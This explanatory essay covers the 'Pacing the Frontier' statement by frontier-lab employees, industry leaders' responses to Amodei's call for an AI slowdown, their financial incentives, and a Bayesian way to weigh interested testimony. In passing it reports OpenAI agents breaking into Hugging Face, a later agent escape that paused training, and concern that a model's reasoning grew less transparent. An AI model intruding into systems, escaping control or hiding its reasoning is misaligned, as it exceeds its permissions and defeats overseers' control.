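The statement *Pacing the Frontier* came out on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It soon had 1,171 signers, all employees of frontier AI companies. They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

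The signers wanted the option of a pause, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". She also reports that, according to experts, the companies want a neutral, government-backed system that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules, much as the two-lab example suggests.

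It is probably right to ask for the ability to slow AI development before wanting to use it. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* argues that without groundwork laid in advance, the world will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, copied the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signers. Of these, 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. Anthropic therefore supplied nearly half, and the list wasn't a representative sample of the industry. In all, 267 of the 1,134 didn't give their names. One who did was Jacob Coxon, who would resign from Anthropic six weeks later.

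OpenAI and Anthropic also publicly endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) contrasted this support with the 2023 pause letter, which came mostly from outside the leading labs. It also reported that critics suspected leading companies that had lost ground of trying to change the rules. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, objected the same day that preaching doom and centralizing control was the more dangerous course, although Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the statement.

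By September 19, *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,386 signers, now including Sutskever and Legg. Sutskever commented that the problem was real but the effort would work only internationally, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

Three of the five second-generation leaders who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk have since signed a request that could one day slow their own companies. They give up little today by signing it, but the request goes further than calling the reduction of extinction risk a priority.

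### The answers to Amodei

In his September 12 essay, Amodei called for the slowdown itself, which made it harder for others in the industry to stay vague. The table shows where the seven leaders stood on both building AI and slowing it.

| Person | July statement | Amodei's call in September |
|---|---|---|
| Ng | Doesn't work for a frontier lab | Called extinction warnings science fiction five days later |
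| Li | No public position found | No public position found |
| Hassabis | Not among the leading names | Called the direction correct |
| Legg | Signed by September 19 | Said it was worth considering |
| Suleyman | Not among the leading names | Shared the aim of safety but attacked Anthropic's training |
| Sutskever | Signed by early August | No public response found |
| Amodei | Signed | Wrote it |

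The site lists the best-known signers first, so Hassabis and Suleyman would probably be near the top if they had signed under their own names. Their absence doesn't show that they disagreed. Two weeks before the statement, Hassabis proposed a body that could coordinate a slowdown. Li's silence is even harder to interpret, since she may not have wanted to join the argument.

Legg thought the companies still had to figure out how a slowdown would work, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). Suleyman's boss, Nadella, was clearer about pacing than Suleyman. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators but didn't want a handful of companies to control the process.

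Altman wrote that AI progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Musk reposted the essay and added, "Dario is right." Zuckerberg replied that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, partly because it faces "significant liability" if its models do harm. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said market forces were enough and no new laws were needed.

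Liability is a reasonable answer to ordinary accidents. In the two-lab example, it would reduce what a careless lab gains by racing. But a company can't pay more than it is worth. A company worth $1 trillion would lose no more from a $20 trillion disaster than from a $2 trillion one, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore weakest for the disasters that worry Amodei most.

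Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a better objection, that a few powerful companies in one country shouldn't write the rules under an antitrust waiver. Amodei does want governments involved, but Gomez is right that rules written by the leading companies could protect their lead even if they also made AI safer.

Governments are the biggest obstacles to a slowdown. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI. China called the pacing proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. If American labs slow down together but Chinese labs don't, Washington will still see the US as pausing alone. Sandra Wachter of Oxford told Huamani and Chan that the necessary cooperation between countries was "highly unrealistic"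 at present.

Labs can pause by themselves, though. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause model training. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September, after another agent escaped, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI is still a leading lab, so the claim that no lab can pause alone is too strong. It is more accurate to say that no lab expects to pause alone for long without falling behind.

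### Who profits from which view

Nearly everyone in this dispute has money or a career at stake. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* observed that the people lobbying hardest for regulation are those with the most to lose from a slowdown. It also noted that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, while a startup would struggle. Amodei owns shares in Anthropic, which customers and governments may trust more because he warns about AI. Hassabis and Legg work for Alphabet, which could pay for safety tests more easily than most companies.

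People who play down the danger have interests too. Ng's AI Fund invests in companies that use AI, and DeepLearning.AI teaches people to build it, so both would suffer if fear led to heavy regulation or discouraged students. Li has just sold World Labs to AMD and become an executive there. AMD's chip sales depend partly on AI growing quickly, as do the even larger sales of Huang's Nvidia. A coordinated slowdown would make it harder for Gomez's and Zuckerberg's companies to overtake the leaders.

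Suleyman's incentives are more mixed. Constantin points out that Microsoft has invested in Anthropic, but that Suleyman wants to "eliminate" what Microsoft pays for Anthropic's models. His attack on how Anthropic trains Claude could help him win customers from Anthropic but reduce the value of Microsoft's stake.

Sutskever's opinions suit SSI well. If superintelligence is dangerous, the world needs a lab devoted to making it safe. If scaling isn't enough, a small lab with new ideas has a chance against much richer ones. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* reports that he is already working on such an idea. SSI's backers Alphabet and Nvidia also sell computing power, so they can profit whether or not SSI succeeds.

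These interests are good reasons to check what people say, but they don't make it false. They affect how much a person's word is worth as evidence. The rule is

new odds = old odds × P(says it, if true) / P(says it, if false)

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, and that an executive who benefits from warning about it would do so 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. The executive's warning should raise your estimate only to about 27%. If someone who stands to lose by speaking would give the warning 50% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it weren't, their warning should raise your estimate from 20% to about 56%. Neither warning should make you less worried, and you can check the reasons given for either without trusting the speaker.

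It is also too easy to explain everything by money. A critic can call Amodei's statements advertising for a powerful product if he says AI is dangerous, or reassurance for customers if he says it is safe. Since this explanation fits whatever he says, it doesn't help us much in understanding why he says it.

Statements against the speaker's own interests deserve more weight. Ng wants to regulate AI applications, which many of the companies he backs sell. Li complained that computing power and talent were concentrating in private companies a few months after her own company raised $1 billion. Suleyman called for outside audits and strong controls on AI in a book he published while running an AI startup. Amodei wants companies to remain open to lawsuits even if they follow the safety law he proposes.

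Legg's refusal to say that AGI has arrived is a weaker example, because he was contradicting Brockman and Huang, who had both pointed to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that competes with his employer's. Similarly, Shah and Dragan of Google DeepMind may well have been right that Astra's reasoning had become worryingly less transparent, but their criticism did Google no harm.

Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic and left the industry. That is strong evidence that Coxon was sincere, but much weaker evidence of how great the danger is, since a sincere person can still be wrong.
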